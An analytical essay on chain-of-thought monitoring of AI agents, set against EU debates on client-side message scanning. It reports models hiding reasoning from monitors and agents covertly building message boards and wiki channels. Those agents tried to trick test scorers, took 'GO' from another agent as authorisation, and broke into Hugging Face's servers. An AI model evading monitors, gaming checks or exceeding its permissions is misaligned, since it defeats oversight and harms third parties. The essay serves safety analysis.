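OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's results. The best model tested before it solved only problems that would take the student about six minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the model took.

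Independent testers got a similar result on a wider range of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time without writing out its reasoning. Astra solved nearly everything in the test, so the estimate is imprecise. It is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but could be as low as eight minutes or as high as an hour. The testers had predicted from data up to April 2026 that models might pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade, so Astra seems to be several years ahead of their prediction.

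These results weaken the argument that a model has to write out any long series of steps. In 2025 a monitor was likely to see part of almost any complicated plan, but now a plan that would take a person half an hour to work out might not appear in the text at all. The results do not show that Astra plans misconduct silently. A model that can solve a problem without writing may still write when nobody stops it, and agents often do jobs that would take a person many hours.

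Models have also become better at controlling what they write. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about the content or style of their reasoning, which it considered good news for monitoring. Larger models did somewhat better, but all of them did worse when they thought for longer. By December, UK AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified material, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that the models in these tests were following explicit instructions, and that the institute gives no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

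The institute found that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether a monitor is present. According to The Stack, a technology news site, OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's model card that the model can make its reasoning less revealing when it knows of a chain-of-thought monitor or has instructions to evade one. Whatever the cause, this resembles human self-censorship more closely than the effect of penalties in training does, because the model changes what it writes during the task. A developer can measure the difference by running the same task with and without a notice that the model is being monitored, which the Wikipedia researchers could not do with the public.

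### Why models write less of their reasoning

The November 2026 study by OpenAI, led by Jeffrey Wang, uses two indirect measures of monitorability, a model's ability to reason without writing and its ability to control what it writes. These abilities have different causes. Reasoning without writing improves mainly as the base model improves. The base model is the result of the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Base models with lower perplexity, meaning they predicted text better, tended to reason better without writing. Control over the written text can increase through reinforcement learning and through training on text that other models produced.

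The finding about perplexity is uncomfortable because developers are trying to make models predict text well in that first stage. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post of 5 December, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done. A strong correlation doesn't prove that lower perplexity causes the change, since better models differ in several ways, but a developer that wants a more capable model will usually get both lower perplexity and the change that comes with it.

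Some changes to a model's architecture also improve unwritten reasoning. Korbak and colleagues based their argument for monitoring on a transformer's fixed stack of layers, which limits how many steps a model can take before it has to write something. A looped transformer sends information through some of its layers several times, so it can take more steps before writing. According to draganover, Astra reportedly uses this design. If so, part of Astra's sudden improvement came from a choice that OpenAI could in principle have made differently.

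Even reasoning that a model does write down can become harder to read. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) examines the odd, seemingly nonsensical wording in some models' chains of thought. It proves that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers allows this drift to continue without limit, while training on worked examples does not. In experiments, the drift appeared when models learned to solve problems that the base model could not. The paper also proves that a developer cannot limit the drift without limiting the model's expected reward. This proof doesn't establish how much reward a developer would have to give up in practice, and a monitor may still understand wording that looks strange to a person.

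Competition makes it harder for a company to accept a less capable model in order to keep its reasoning readable, because the company risks losing customers to a competitor that does not make that sacrifice. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race toward models that cannot be monitored. He had helped write the 2025 position paper that asked developers to measure and report how monitorable their models are. Publishing these measurements can warn others that monitoring is getting weaker, but it does not remove the risk of losing customers.

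### Monitors that read internal activity

If a model doesn't write its reasoning down, a monitor could look for it in the numbers the model computes as it works. OpenAI's activation probes do this for particular warning signs. Anthropic has gone further with tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable text. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that such tools now form the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

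Translations of a model's internal activity are hard to check. A reviewer can at least confirm that an agent wrote a sentence quoted from its chain of thought, but needs other evidence that a tool is right when it translates internal activity into "the model is planning to hide this file". Developers can get such evidence from staged tests, for example by giving a model a secret instruction and checking whether the tool finds it, but a tool that passes may still miss a goal that nobody planted.

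Internal monitors might also have the problem that Baker and colleagues found. If a developer lowered a model's reward whenever an internal monitor flagged it, training could favour internal activity that the monitor does not recognise. Reading internal activity is a useful second source of evidence, especially for short plans that the model never writes down, but it needs the same protection from training as written reasoning does. Tomek Korbak, then on OpenAI's technical staff, said after Astra's release that chain-of-thought monitoring had "no good substitute now", according to The Stack.

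### Reading the reasoning without training on it

Under the proposed rule, developers may read a model's reasoning and stop or investigate an agent because of it, but should not let it affect the model's reward. Baker and colleagues' results are a good reason to follow this rule. A developer that trains on the reasoning may get somewhat better behaviour now but no longer know how much misconduct remains.

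Following the rule does not guarantee that reasoning will stay informative. Training on final answers can also affect the chain of thought, and a new model trained on an older model's output can pick up its uninformative habits. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that these effects matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI, and warns against focusing too much on that mistake. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that a badly designed reward can make reasoning harder to monitor even if no grader reads it. Developers therefore have to keep measuring monitorability even when they follow the rule.

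Fixing misconduct that a monitor finds also puts indirect pressure on the model. Suppose agents exploit ten loopholes in their training tasks equally often, and the monitor recognises the cheating in eight. If the developer closes those eight and agents do not switch to the other two, cheating falls by 80%, but the monitor's detection rate falls from 80% to zero. Detection fails even though no agent has learned to hide anything, because the developer has removed only the cases the monitor could recognise, much as arrests remove the offenders whom a scanner can find. The absence of flags is therefore no longer reassuring.

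This objection is correct, but it would be unreasonable to leave known loopholes open to keep the monitor's detection rate high. Closing a loophole removes an opportunity to cheat, whereas a penalty for flagged cheating rewards an agent for cheating undetected. Repairs also probably create much weaker pressure towards undetected cheating, because staff might make only a few dozen during a training run, while a penalty can affect every attempt. That pressure would grow if developers automated the repairs, or if they trained many versions of a model and kept the one with the fewest flags. Choosing a version that way is close to training against the monitor, even though its flags never affected the reward.

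A developer can limit the problem by keeping one monitor out of the repair process and using it only for measurement. In the example, if the reserved monitor detected cheating through one of the remaining loopholes, the developer would know that the repair was incomplete. A reserved monitor with the same blind spots as the first would miss the same cheating, so it should use a different model or different evidence.

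Newer research suggests that a complete ban on training on a model's reasoning may be too broad. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's output, meaning how much knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The method uses no monitor, so the model gains nothing by evading one. It improved monitorability in all three models tested whose reasoning had become less monitorable, including one that had been trained against a monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been damaged. However, a text can predict an answer well without giving the real reason for it. An agent that writes "I will recommend the first supplier" makes its recommendation predictable, but it may have left out that it is following an instruction on the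 supplier's website.

Another method uses the monitor's flags without penalizing the model. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) add an extra set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to the model. When a monitor flags an attempt as cheating, what the model learns from that attempt goes only into the extra set, which the developer deletes after training. The model still gets its normal reward, so it has no incentive to hide the cheating from the monitor.

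Deleting the extra parameters reduced or stopped the cheating, including kinds the monitor could not detect, and the models kept their improvement on the intended task. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports tests on models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, and a similar effect when a 32-billion-parameter model learned from other models' recorded attempts. Hu and colleagues caution that their experiments used small models and simple monitors. It is too early to rely on the method for a model like Astra.

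Both methods suggest that a model should never earn a higher reward because a monitor failed to flag it. This rule is narrower than a ban on all training that involves the reasoning. It would still forbid the penalties that Baker and colleagues tested, but allow training that makes reasoning more informative. Until someone shows that such training works on the most capable models, the broader ban is the safer default, partly because software can check compliance more easily. The software only has to check whether a grader had access to the reasoning, whereas the narrower rule requires someone to work out what the model gained from what it wrote.

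## When agents exchange messages outside the watched channel

Critics of message scanning argue that it moves crime elsewhere instead of stopping it. If one messaging service starts scanning, determined offenders can switch to one that doesn't. They can also stay and encrypt a file with a separate program before attaching it, so the app's scanner can examine only scrambled data. The scanner still searches everyone else's messages after the people it was meant to catch have evaded it.

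Many offenders stay on services known to scan, as the 21 million reports of 2020 show. Those reports don't measure how many have left, because a scanner can't detect people who no longer use the service. One person can also account for many reports. The criminals who moved from EncroChat to Sky ECC were probably more careful than most people who share abuse images. Displacement therefore makes a scanner less effective but not useless, because the police still catch careless offenders but lose many of the careful ones.

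AI agents can also communicate in places their developer did not provide for that purpose. Two groups of OpenAI's agents set up unsanctioned channels in 2026, and the records are detailed enough to test how far the displacement argument applies to agents.

### The message board on an internal server

OpenAI meant most of its agents in training and testing to work alone. For some tasks it gives them a tool for delegating work and talking to each other, but the agents in this incident did not have it. They did share an internal service that supplied software packages. On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began adding their own. OpenAI's technical report on the incident calls the result an "emergent" message board. Agents later used it to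 tell each other how to reach the internet, which many of them were not supposed to access.

By 4 July the agents were using the service so heavily that it stopped working. Security staff took it offline the next day and rebuilt it, which unintentionally erased the board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents had a new board on the rebuilt service.

The July tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure hacking ability. In each task, an agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some of those were impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to take part. Many of the agents that used the board were evidently stuck and kept trying.

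Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Over 50 agents joined within the first few hours. Some took on particular jobs, and one agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents worked mostly on finding ways to trick the program that scored the tests. They looked for clues about that program at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and on 11 July they broke into its servers. About 700 agents took part. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the intrusion quickly joined it.

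Many of the agents recognised that this went beyond their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no permission. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents, so messages on the board could change an agent's goals as well as its knowledge.

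### The posts on public wikis

The other group of agents had the harmless task of looking up information on the web within a time limit. They were meant only to read web pages, but they found a way to write on them and left answers for each other on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit.

Four outside researchers published the case on 4 September, and *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises their timeline. Agents made test edits on a wiki on 11 May and began posting on DseWiki on 24 May. Accounts differ on when the incident started because some count from the first attempt and others from the first successful post (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*). A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleaned them up. Activity surged on 16 June, and agents made about 13,000 edits over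 the following week. Activity fell to zero on 22 June, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July.

The researchers reconstructed about 18,000 posts. According to TechSpot, their published dataset lists 14,666 edits under 3,103 agent names. There may have been fewer agents than names, because nothing prevented an agent from using several.

When the moderator began deleting pages in June, agents made backup copies and told each other where to find them. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI opened the site. The researchers infer that OpenAI employees saw the posts and shut the agents down. The timing makes this a reasonable inference, but OpenAI did not say when it learned of the activity. It acknowledged only after the researchers' publication that its agents had used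 wikis as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

Agents may have used many other sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who traced likely agent activity to at least 14, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. Most of these sites had only a few posts, and the volunteers could not link most of them to any company. The original researchers added ten sites to their own report. According to Fortune (2026), they believe these agents were a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face. One of the researchers, Cormac Slade Byrd, said the agents had "tried a variety of venues".

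### Whether the agents were avoiding a monitor

An offender may leave a scanned service to avoid being watched, but neither incident provides much evidence that the agents acted for that reason. OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on the July tests. The agents were trying to get help from each other and had no official channel for doing so, so they had none to abandon.

OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training with its collaboration tool, which teaches models that working together is useful. In training, an agent would often leave a note somewhere as a reminder to itself. Another agent would find the note, infer that other agents were present, and start using the same place to communicate. Some of the wiki posts contained tips on hiding from human monitors, and agents in July tried to alter their records to fool the automated scorer, but this doesn't show that monitoring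 drove them to set up the channels.

The agents' responses to channel closures are better evidence of displacement. After the moderator deleted wiki pages, agents made copies, and after OpenAI erased the first internal board, agents built another within three days. Deleting the pages and the board achieved little while the agents were still running. If the researchers are right about the wiki, stopping the agents worked much better. A messaging company has no equivalent option, because it can close a user's account but can't stop that person from opening one somewhere else.

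People who switch services also have to persuade their contacts to follow, which probably keeps some offenders from switching. Agents seem to face a similar constraint, because a message board is useful only if other agents read it. In July, some agents set up another board about five hours before the main one, but it got far less use. Most of the known wiki posts were also on a single site.

Training may make it easier for agents to find each other again. The model behind most of the July activity had been in training while the first board existed. Willison suggests that training might also have taught the wiki agents which site to use, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. If training had this effect, the model kept the learned behavior even after the board and its messages were erased. The evidence is only suggestive, because nobody has compared these agents with an otherwise identical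 model trained without access to a board.

The reply that many offenders stay on the watched channel is less reassuring for agents. Each offender a message scanner catches is a gain, even if others escape. OpenAI's July tests launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the main board were roughly 1% to 6% of the total. Most agents stayed off that board, but those on it would still have been enough to break into another company.

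However, a developer can place its monitor where changing channels makes little difference. A scanner inside one messaging app misses messages a person sends through another, but a monitor that reads everything an agent writes can see a message before the agent posts it, whether on an internal server or a German wiki. But some agents in July set up programs that sent information to the board after the agents had finished, so a monitor would have had to recognise each program's purpose when the agent wrote it. A developer also cannot read the reasoning of agents that another company runs.

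Developers can also give agents less reason to use unsanctioned channels. Mowshowitz passes on a suggestion that they give agents an open place to communicate with each other and with people. This might help in ordinary work, but it would spoil a test of what one agent can do alone. OpenAI is instead training its models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken. This seems promising because so much of the discussion in July was about the impossible tasks, but it would not have removed the wiki agents' motive, which was to finish on time.

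### What people noticed before the alert of 19 July

People had several chances to recognise what the agents were doing. The dates below come from OpenAI's accounts, except those of the wiki visits, which the outside researchers identified.

| Date in 2026 | What people or security tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the first board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
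| 21–22 June | Visitors from addresses linked to OpenAI opened DseWiki | The wiki activity stopped |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and staff traced it to agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Staff investigating the outage found that agents had taken control of the package service | Staff rebuilt the service, and testing resumed two days later |
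| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving the package service's credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day |

OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the board or how significant the agents' communication was. That suggests a failure to pass on what the team had seen in May. The staff who responded on 27 June did know about the board, though, which complicates this explanation. Their advice may have seemed sensible at the time, since suspicious network activity is unsurprising in a test of hacking ability. But they had found agents communicating when they were supposed to be isolated, and the test continued for another week until the service failed.

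The three security investigations began with network activity, an outage and an unusual use of credentials, all side effects of what the agents were doing, and not because anyone had read the agents' messages. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its own data.

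### Readable messages that no monitor was reading

After the incident, OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitors to search the records of a training run that had contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant during the run, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, had risen sharply. To notice that rise, a developer would have had to record how serious each case was as well as count flags.

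OpenAI says its late-August monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been by about 10 July, nine days before the actual alert. The estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. OpenAI also doesn't say how many false alarms the system would have raised. Even so, there are two reasons to think a much weaker monitor could have found the board.

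The base rate in the tests was high. If 1% to 6% of the agents were using the board, and a monitor caught 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, roughly half to 86% of its flags would be correct. That share would fall below 1% if only one run in 10,000 contained misconduct.

The other is that a monitor has to discover a shared channel only once. Agents sent more than a thousand messages in the first few hours. If a monitor recognised one message in a hundred, and its errors were independent, the chance of missing all of the first thousand would be 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true chance would be higher, but the monitor would have had to be almost incapable of recognising this kind of message to miss the board entirely. Police had a similar advantage with EncroChat, where breaking into one network gave them access to the messages of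 many suspects.

The text was mostly readable. One agent that came across the board wrote "We've found other agents!" in its reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that agents were often explicit about wanting to trick the scorer and did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning. The investigators could not interpret every passage, though, and some posts were long strings of abbreviations and invented names. They also had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, to get through more than a thousand very long transcripts, and a small share of the communication was missing from their data. These problems make it hard to reconstruct who did what, but they matter less for noticing that agents meant to be isolated were writing to each other.

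OpenAI already had the agents' reasoning and the contents of the board on systems it controlled. The wiki posts were on public pages, where a moderator noticed them within about ten days. The main failures were therefore in coverage and in how people handled warnings, and neither incident is good evidence that developers need a new way to access hidden messages. An end-to-end encrypted messaging service has a different problem, because wider coverage and faster warnings would not let the company read the messages on its servers.

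That conclusion depends on agents continuing to write in a form others can read. OpenAI reports that in July one group of agents encrypted an archive of private data before putting it in a public place. Someone who found only the archive could not have read it, although OpenAI still had the record of how it got there. If agents routinely encrypted their messages and also did more of their reasoning without writing it down, as newer models such as Astra can, a developer would be in much the same position as the messaging company.

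Before the incident, OpenAI was monitoring models' reasoning in many of its most advanced training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not in these tests. It had switched off safeguards that block dangerous requests because they would have prevented it from measuring the models' full hacking ability. A monitor that only read the reasoning would not have interfered with that measurement, so the purpose of the tests does not explain why there wasn't one.

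OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring during tool use in reinforcement learning and evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in July. For models in Astra's class, the requirement also covers all other tool use. This would have closed the gap in July, but it doesn't cover less capable models, which may also find places to communicate, even if they can do less damage there.

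OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a test if nobody responds to an alert quickly enough. That would help if the person on call slept through an alert, but it would have made no difference on 27 June, when staff responded, found the board and let the test continue. The company's plan to define which behaviour staff must escalate is more relevant to that case. The plan lists unauthorised coordination between agents as one such behaviour, and also calls for clearer rules on who can stop a test. If those rules had required staff to stop the test on finding an unsanctioned message board, the warning of 27 June would have been enough to end it.

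## Function creep and the privacy of the people involved

OpenAI's July incident is a good argument for reading more of what agents write, because the company had the text but no monitor was reading it. Supporters of message scanning make a similar argument from undetected abuse. Their opponents reply that a surveillance system tends to expand beyond its original purpose, which they call function creep. A scanner's operator can look for more kinds of material, search more people's messages or use the results for more purposes. A safeguard against one of these expansions may not prevent the others.

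### What the software looks for

A scanner that matches perceptual hashes contains only a list of codes, and nothing in a code indicates whether the original picture showed child abuse or a protest poster. Somebody can make the scanner look for the poster just by adding its code to the list, without changing the software.

Apple's safeguards focused on who could add codes and who would review the matches. Two research groups have tested whether a scanner could serve a second purpose even if every picture on its list looked illegal to the people who approved the list.

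Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, considered a supplier of hashing software who wants to find a particular person. They trained a neural-network hash to recognise copies of known images and, secretly, the face of a chosen individual. It identified that person 67% of the time in photos it had never seen, and was no worse at recognising copies. Activating the hidden purpose required adding only one entry to the list of hashes to match, made from a picture that looked illegal. The software did not flag faces in general, so an outsider who tested it on random portraits would probably have noticed nothing.

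Apple's threshold of 30 matches would offer limited protection here. If the 67% holds for each photo, 45 pictures of the target are enough to produce about 30 matches, and the target's own phone could easily hold that many. Human review would help more, because a reviewer who saw holiday photos would not report them as abuse. But Jain and colleagues assume that the attacker can see the matched photos, for instance because the law requires every match to go to a public authority. Their result is a strong argument against letting one body both supply the software and receive the matches. It is a weaker argument against Apple's design, where the attacker would have needed help from Apple's engineers and probably its reviewers.

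A scanner could also be used to watch a place. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (Hooda, Labunets and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a room in an art gallery where visitors photograph the paintings and each other. If the list has entries matching views of the room, the visitors' phones will report their photos, giving whoever receives them something close to a camera there. The researchers tested this on NeuralHash and Meta's PDQ, using photos of real places and harmless pictures in place of illegal ones. By altering 5% of the list, they reached surveillance rates of more than 40%.

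On a list of a million codes, 5% would be 50,000 entries, which would be hard to add without several child-protection bodies noticing. An attacker interested in a single room might need far fewer, but the 5% figure doesn't show that. More troubling, scanners that were better at recognising altered copies of illegal pictures were also easier to misuse in this way. The tolerance that lets a scanner match a cropped abuse image also lets it match a photo of the gallery taken from a slightly different angle. Making a scanner harder to evade can therefore make it more useful for surveillance. Hooda and colleagues take no position on whether anyone should deploy such scanners, and neither study found a government that had done this.

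### Known images, new images and grooming in the EU talks

European governments disagree about how much a scanner should look for. According to a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November, summarised by the anoni.net community, at least nine member states want providers to be free to search for known abuse images, new images and grooming. Several others accept searches for known and new images, and some want searches for known images only. France and Hungary called grooming a red line. Italy took nearly the opposite view in a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). It opposed letting private and largely non-European companies carry out mass scanning, and wanted detection limited to known material under independent oversight.

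Parliament also wants to limit detection to known material. In the September round of talks, it asked that providers connect to a database at a planned EU centre and search only for material in it, according to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*. Child-rights groups object that this leaves out too much. Eurochild quotes a coalition it belongs to as calling for both a permanent legal basis for voluntary detection of every form of abuse, including grooming, and a duty to detect known images.

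Their best argument is that a list of known images cannot include pictures of a child whose abuse began last week, although matching may still lead police to the abuser if that person also shares old pictures. Spain's representative said that civil-society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. That is weaker support for searching private messages, because TikTok is mainly for public posts, and the negotiators largely agree about searching those.

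Limiting scanning to known images keeps the error rate down and also makes the software harder to repurpose. A grooming detector has to read whole conversations, which software that only compares pictures never does. A provider with such a detector can train it on different examples to look for signs of drug dealing or political extremism. Extending an image scanner to those subjects would be much harder, because most of the evidence is in words. A government that permits grooming detection would therefore be permitting a far more adaptable tool, even if it has no plans to extend its use.

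### Everyone's messages or a suspect's

Under the temporary law, a provider can search its users' unencrypted messages without suspecting any of them. Reuter lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as the companies that do so. When Parliament debated an extension this year, members voted 458 to 103, with 63 abstentions, for one with much tighter limits. The majority wanted providers to search only for material already identified or flagged, and only among users whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected of a connection to it, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*. The version that came into force in July does not limit searches to suspects.

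Parliament wants the permanent regulation to let authorities compel a provider to search messages, but only a suspect's messages and only with a judge's prior approval. The member states would not compel providers to search, but would let them search everyone's messages voluntarily.

Rudl reports member states' concern that if providers were ordered to search only individual suspects, the number of abuse images found could drop below what voluntary scanning achieves now. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026), citing leaked minutes, reports that they also doubt such orders would be much use, since police who already suspect someone can investigate in other ways, such as requesting the person's data from the provider. Both practical objections are sound. A search limited to suspects will miss offenders whom nobody suspects, and general scanning exists largely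 to find them. But its opponents object to it because it searches people who are not under suspicion, so better technology cannot remove the disagreement.

The European Commission has been less consistent. In December 2025 its home affairs commissioner, Magnus Brunner, told a parliamentary committee that he preferred Parliament's position to the Council's, although he still favoured the Commission's original draft, according to TechRadar. Less than a year later, the Commission complained that Parliament's negotiators were extremely unyielding, according to the cable described in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. CADE's *The European Commission proposes extending interim rules on voluntary detection* reports that the Commission's main argument for the temporary law was that a gap in voluntary scanning would make it easier for offenders to share material and groom children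 undetected.

When EU privacy rules began to cover messaging services in December 2020, Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU. Over the next eighteen weeks, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children counted 58% fewer reports connected with the EU. The number of reports doesn't show how many offenders were caught or children rescued, and many reports concern the same few pictures. Even so, police lost more than half of these leads within months, and anyone who wants to end general scanning should accept that some abuse will go undiscovered as a result.

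Meister reports, however, that the Council's legal service considers it unlawful to search private communications without suspicion, and that it rejected the compromise under discussion in June for that reason. This opinion deserves particular weight because the lawyers were advising the governments that want the scanning. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens in Parliament, also argues that no court would uphold a text that allows mass surveillance. The German Bar Association adds that such surveillance doesn't become lawful just because companies carry it out voluntarily.

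"Targeted" searches could also cover a great many people. One compromise would allow searches of specific parts of a service or, where possible, of individual users. One such part could be a large social network's direct messages, which might belong to a hundred million people. A proposal now under discussion would keep general voluntary scanning and add broader orders. Konstantin Macher of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German digital-rights group, called this ridiculous because the negotiators were supposed to be choosing between the two.

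Small differences in wording matter for encrypted messages too. In July Parliament voted to exclude from the temporary law messages that are end-to-end encrypted, were encrypted earlier or "will be" encrypted later, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). The words "will be" are meant to cover client-side scanning, because the scanner reads a message before the phone encrypts it and a lawyer could otherwise argue that the message is not yet encrypted.

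### Does one search lead to another?

Apple explained why it had dropped its plan in August 2023, after the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, asked it to find and remove abuse images in iCloud. In a letter that Wired published, Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning every user's stored data would give data thieves new openings to exploit and could lead to a "slippery slope of unintended consequences". He said that searching for one type of content could prepare the way for bulk surveillance and create a desire to search encrypted messaging systems for other types.

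In 2021 Apple had argued that its design answered this objection, and had promised to refuse any government that asked it to add other material to the list. But the law could override that promise, because a company that sells phones in a country has to obey its courts. By the time of the letter, Apple no longer relied on these safeguards, which is significant because it had designed them. The letter mentioned no government request to add material, so it is evidence of what Apple had come to fear, not of anything that had happened. Apple also had a reputation for privacy to protect.

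Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson gave the best-known reply to the critics in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). Both were technical directors in British intelligence, Levy at the National Cyber Security Centre and Robinson at its parent agency, GCHQ. They argued that people should judge specific designs meant to address specific harms, rather than client-side scanning in general. They had found no reason why client-side scanning could not be done safely in many situations. For example, if child-protection groups in several countries must approve every entry on the list of images to scan for, no single government can add a political image.

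That is a fair answer to the fear that somebody will secretly corrupt the list. It works less well against the attack that Jain and colleagues tested, where the list passes inspection but the software has a hidden purpose. And even a design that makes a scanner difficult to extend without permission can't prevent a parliament from granting that permission by publicly changing the rules.

Some evidence supports the argument that one step will lead to another. In 2004 the British telecoms company BT built a filter, Cleanfeed, to block web pages on the Internet Watch Foundation's list of abuse material. In 2011, at the request of film studios, the High Court ordered BT to use the same technology to block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. It would have been much harder to argue that blocking was feasible and affordable if BT had not already been doing it for seven years.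 Hash matching has also spread. Companies first used it on a large scale against child abuse images, and in 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes of terrorist material.

Neither extension was secret, and many people would approve of both. They show that an existing system makes the next use cheaper and easier to order, but not that the next use will be oppressive.

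The EU's temporary law has lasted much longer than planned. It was due to expire in August 2024, according to CADE's *Commission proposes extending interim CSAM detection rules until 2028*, and the Council now wants to make the exception permanent. Meister reports that some companies even kept scanning after it lapsed in April 2026. However, the law still lets companies look for almost the same things. Italy's statement describes the July law as a replica of the 2021 one, and both cover grooming. Negotiators have also provisionally excluded encrypted chats, contrary to critics' predictions.

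The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the slippery-slope argument. Temporary powers tend to last, and a working system attracts new uses. Anyone who predicts a particular extension should still explain who would want it, who could order it and why the existing safeguards would fail. Opponents had to organise for several years to get encrypted messages out of the EU draft, and the December proposal to delete the protection for those messages suggests that they will have to continue.

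### Personal data in an agent's reasoning

A language-model monitor is the easiest to repurpose of the detectors discussed so far, because it has no list of codes and its operator can widen the search by editing a sentence. If its instructions are to look for signs that the agent is exceeding its authority, someone can add "or that the customer is breaking the law" in less than a minute. The operator doesn't need new pictures, training examples or agreement from a child-protection body.

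Monitoring an agent's internal communications would also expose a lot of private information. An agent that books a medical appointment has to work with the patient's name, symptoms and free afternoons, and it is likely to repeat them as it plans. Green and colleagues found in *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) that reasoning often contained sensitive details about a user even when the final answer left them out. When they let models reason for longer, the answers became more careful with private information, but the reasoning contained more of it. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is also easier to monitor, so developers who lengthen it to improve monitoring also expose more about the user.

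Many of the people whose data an agent repeats are not its users. Suppose someone asks an agent to sort a year of email. The inbox holds messages from 300 people, including a sister who wrote about her divorce and a colleague who is looking for another job. None of them agreed to this, and most will never know that an agent read their messages, let alone that a second model read the agent's notes about them.

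A developer might reply that the monitor runs on servers that already hold the text, and that no person reads the text unless the monitor flags something. Supporters of client-side scanning similarly say that law-abiding people lose no privacy, because the phone does the comparing and lawful pictures never leave it.

Balsa and Shvartzshnaider (2023), in *When PETs misbehave*, answer this with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. It holds that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits the setting, and that secrecy is only one part of this. Judging a flow requires knowing whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. A clinic can properly send a patient's diagnosis to a specialist in confidence, but sending it to the patient's employer would violate the patient's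 privacy even if the message were perfectly encrypted.

In liberal societies, police who want to wiretap someone are expected to get a warrant by showing a judge evidence against that particular person. Client-side scanning passes information to the authorities without a warrant, so Balsa and Shvartzshnaider conclude that it breaks an established norm regardless of where the computing takes place. They add that scanning reveals something about everybody, because the authorities can infer that the owner of a phone that reports nothing is probably innocent.

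The missing warrant is the stronger of these points. The absence of a report usually reveals very little, though how much depends on the base rate. If one person in 10,000 has illegal pictures and the scanner detects 95% of such people, the absence of a report lowers the chance that a given person has any from one in 10,000 to about one in 200,000, but the authorities had little reason to suspect that person in the first place. A warrant matters regardless of these numbers, because it determines whether the search may happen.

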